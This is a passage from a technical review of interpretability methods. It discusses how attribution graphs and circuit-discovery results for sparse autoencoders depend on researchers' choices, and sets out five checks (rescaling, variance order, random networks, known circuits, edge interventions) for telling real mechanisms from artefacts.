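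The prediction often fails for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features. Li set one feature to zero in five public pairs of SAEs at adjacent layers. In 74% to 89% of cases, this changed which features the next SAE selected. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for most of the total change in activation. A standard attribution graph includes only the features that were active before the intervention, so it misses every feature that becomes active afterward.

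Li proposed updating all the scores and then selecting the top k again. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, this lowered the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the intervention would change the model's verb choice. The features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change in the activation vector than occurred in the model. An edge can therefore describe the SAE's behaviour accurately and still overstate the change in the language model.

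The problem was much smaller for SAEs with a ReLU encoder. Zeroing a feature in these SAEs also often switched others on or off, but the switched features accounted for only 5% of the change.

### How much do intervention-based graphs depend on the researcher's choices?

Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that left a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M, small enough to label by hand. This circuit recovered only 21% of the model's performance on the task, measured from a baseline with every node ablated. It can still show part of the mechanism, but a lower threshold would have produced a larger graph that explained more.

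The choice of prompts can change the graph even when the method and task stay the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to copy a sequence of tokens, and the prompts differed in how common those tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but each worked about as well on the other's prompts. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

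Repeated runs on prompts of the same kind also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that a discovery algorithm may return one of many equally good subgraphs. In a model without a known circuit, a high structural Hamming distance (SHD) between two graphs therefore doesn't prove that one is wrong. Tests of whole components can also mislead. In the same study, keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

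The choice of units also affects circuit size. In the subject-verb experiments by Marks and colleagues, circuits made of neurons needed many more nodes than circuits made of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran the same tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded neurons inside the MLP instead of the coordinates of its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also changed the gradient method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. Much of the apparent advantage of SAE features came from where and how researchers had measured the neurons.

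Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed SAE features that respond to a single word and measured how much the model's score for that word fell. The drop depended on the SAE family, even when the language model was the same. In one family, the word returned to within twice its original rank at least 96% of the time, which suggests that other features made up for the loss.

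Backup of this kind can make an intervention miss a real edge. Suppose two attention heads each supply a name to a later component, and either one is enough. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both stops the model from giving the right answer. Scores for single edges can't represent this interaction, which Tan and colleagues measure by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect.

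Interventions are still stronger evidence than correlations, even though these choices affect which real effects a graph includes and how large they appear. Changing one activation while the model runs gives direct evidence about what that activation influences, which a regression on recorded activations can't provide.

### Five checks for a learned graph

The five checks below test for different errors, so passing one does not make the others unnecessary.

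| Check | Result that suggests an artefact | Result that fits a real mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale activations without changing the network's function, then learn the graph again | Arrows reverse, or edges appear or vanish | Edges and directions stay the same |
| Compare the arrows with variance order and layer order | Arrows follow variance where the two orders disagree | Arrows follow the layers where the two orders disagree |
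| Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights | The same distinctive structure appears | The structure disappears |
| Test the method on a network with a known circuit | The graph is no better than simple baselines | The graph contains most true edges and few false ones |
| Intervene on both ends of an edge | Changing the source leaves the target unchanged | Changing the source changes the target, but not the reverse |

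#### Rescaling

Seng and colleagues ran this rescaling test on the protein data, and an analyst can run it on saved activations without rerunning the network. At least one rescaling should reverse the order of the variances, because small random factors might leave most of that order intact. The main thing to count is how many arrows reverse for Causal Concept Graphs, and how many edges appear, vanish or change rank for CircuitLasso. Neither Meherab and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report such a test.

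#### Variance order and layer order

A general DAG learner can get the direction of most edges between layers right by following variance, without learning the order of computation. Suppose it draws 100 such edges and 90 point forward. If variance rises with depth in those 90 pairs and falls with depth in the other ten, every edge points toward the unit with the larger variance, so variance order explains all 100 directions. Pairs in which the later unit has the smaller variance matter most, because a least-squares learner then tends to draw the edge backward, against the direction of computation in the architecture.

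The analyst should also run sortnregress on the same table. If it gives nearly the same graph, the more complicated learner has added little. Causal Concept Graphs cover only one layer, so layer order can't help there. Meherab and colleagues could still compare their arrows with the features' mean squares, but they don't report doing so. CircuitLasso follows layer order by design, so a more useful baseline for it would be a graph that links the most strongly correlated pairs across earlier and later layers.

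#### Random networks

Interpretability methods can find convincing patterns in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social judgement in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result from feeding 300 film-review sentences to a language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could partly predict this.

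SAE features have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on ordinary and randomised Pythia models. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the features scored about equally well for both, so clear labels on a graph's nodes are weak evidence that the graph shows learned reasoning. The features in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike those in trained models, did not become more complex in later layers.

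A random network still has a mechanism, since changing an early activation usually changes later ones. Interventions could therefore confirm edges in a graph learned from it. Comparing a trained network with a random one tests claims about what the model has learned, not whether its graph shows mechanism. If the LogiQA graph looked just as chain-like with random weights, its shape would have to come from the prompts or the method rather than learned deduction.

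How the researcher randomises the weights affects what the comparison can show. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and also tested models as they were before training. Matching the mean and variance helps when studying scale, because activations might then grow with depth much as they do in the trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising one block at a time or using partly trained models.

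*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, used an early version of this control for circuit discovery. It shuffled parts of a model's attention weights and MLP biases to destroy the behaviour under study. If an algorithm still finds a circuit for that behaviour, parts of that circuit are probably spurious. Meherab and colleagues compared their graph with a random graph, which is a different test because the activations still come from the trained model. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues report learning a graph from a randomised network.

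#### Known circuits

CircuitLasso has been checked this way, with the mixed results above, but Causal Concept Graphs have not. Failure on InterpBench would be more informative than success, because its transformers are small and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues point out that a method that can't recover the circuits in these transformers is unlikely to do better on a large language model.

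Researchers could also use InterpBench to test directly whether least squares learns arrow directions from activations. They could run NOTEARS on the same tables as CircuitLasso, but without the layer order, and count how many arrows point forward. Rerunning it with the columns rescaled would show how many of those forward arrows depended on the original variances.

#### Interventions on edges

A researcher can test an edge from A to B by setting A to its value from another prompt and dividing the resulting change in B by B's standard deviation. The result doesn't depend on either feature's units. If the edge is meant to represent a direct effect, the researcher should also hold fixed any recorded units between A and B. Equally correlated pairs with no edge between them are a useful control. If changing A affects B just as much in those pairs, the graph provides no information beyond the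 correlations.

The reverse test, changing B and measuring A, matters only for graphs that contain backward arrows. The features in a Causal Concept Graph share a layer, so testing its edges would require measuring effects on later tokens as the model generates text.

The edges in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* come from ablating features and measuring the next layer, so the graph passes a version of this check by construction. Marks and colleagues estimate edge effects from gradients. Yin and colleagues tested features in the running model but removed edges only in their regression. Meherab and colleagues made all their changes in the fitted graph.

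Computing time is a weak reason to skip the intervention experiment once a graph exists, because researchers need to change only the features with outgoing edges. In Li's timings, rerunning the network exactly was faster than using the corrected attribution graph.
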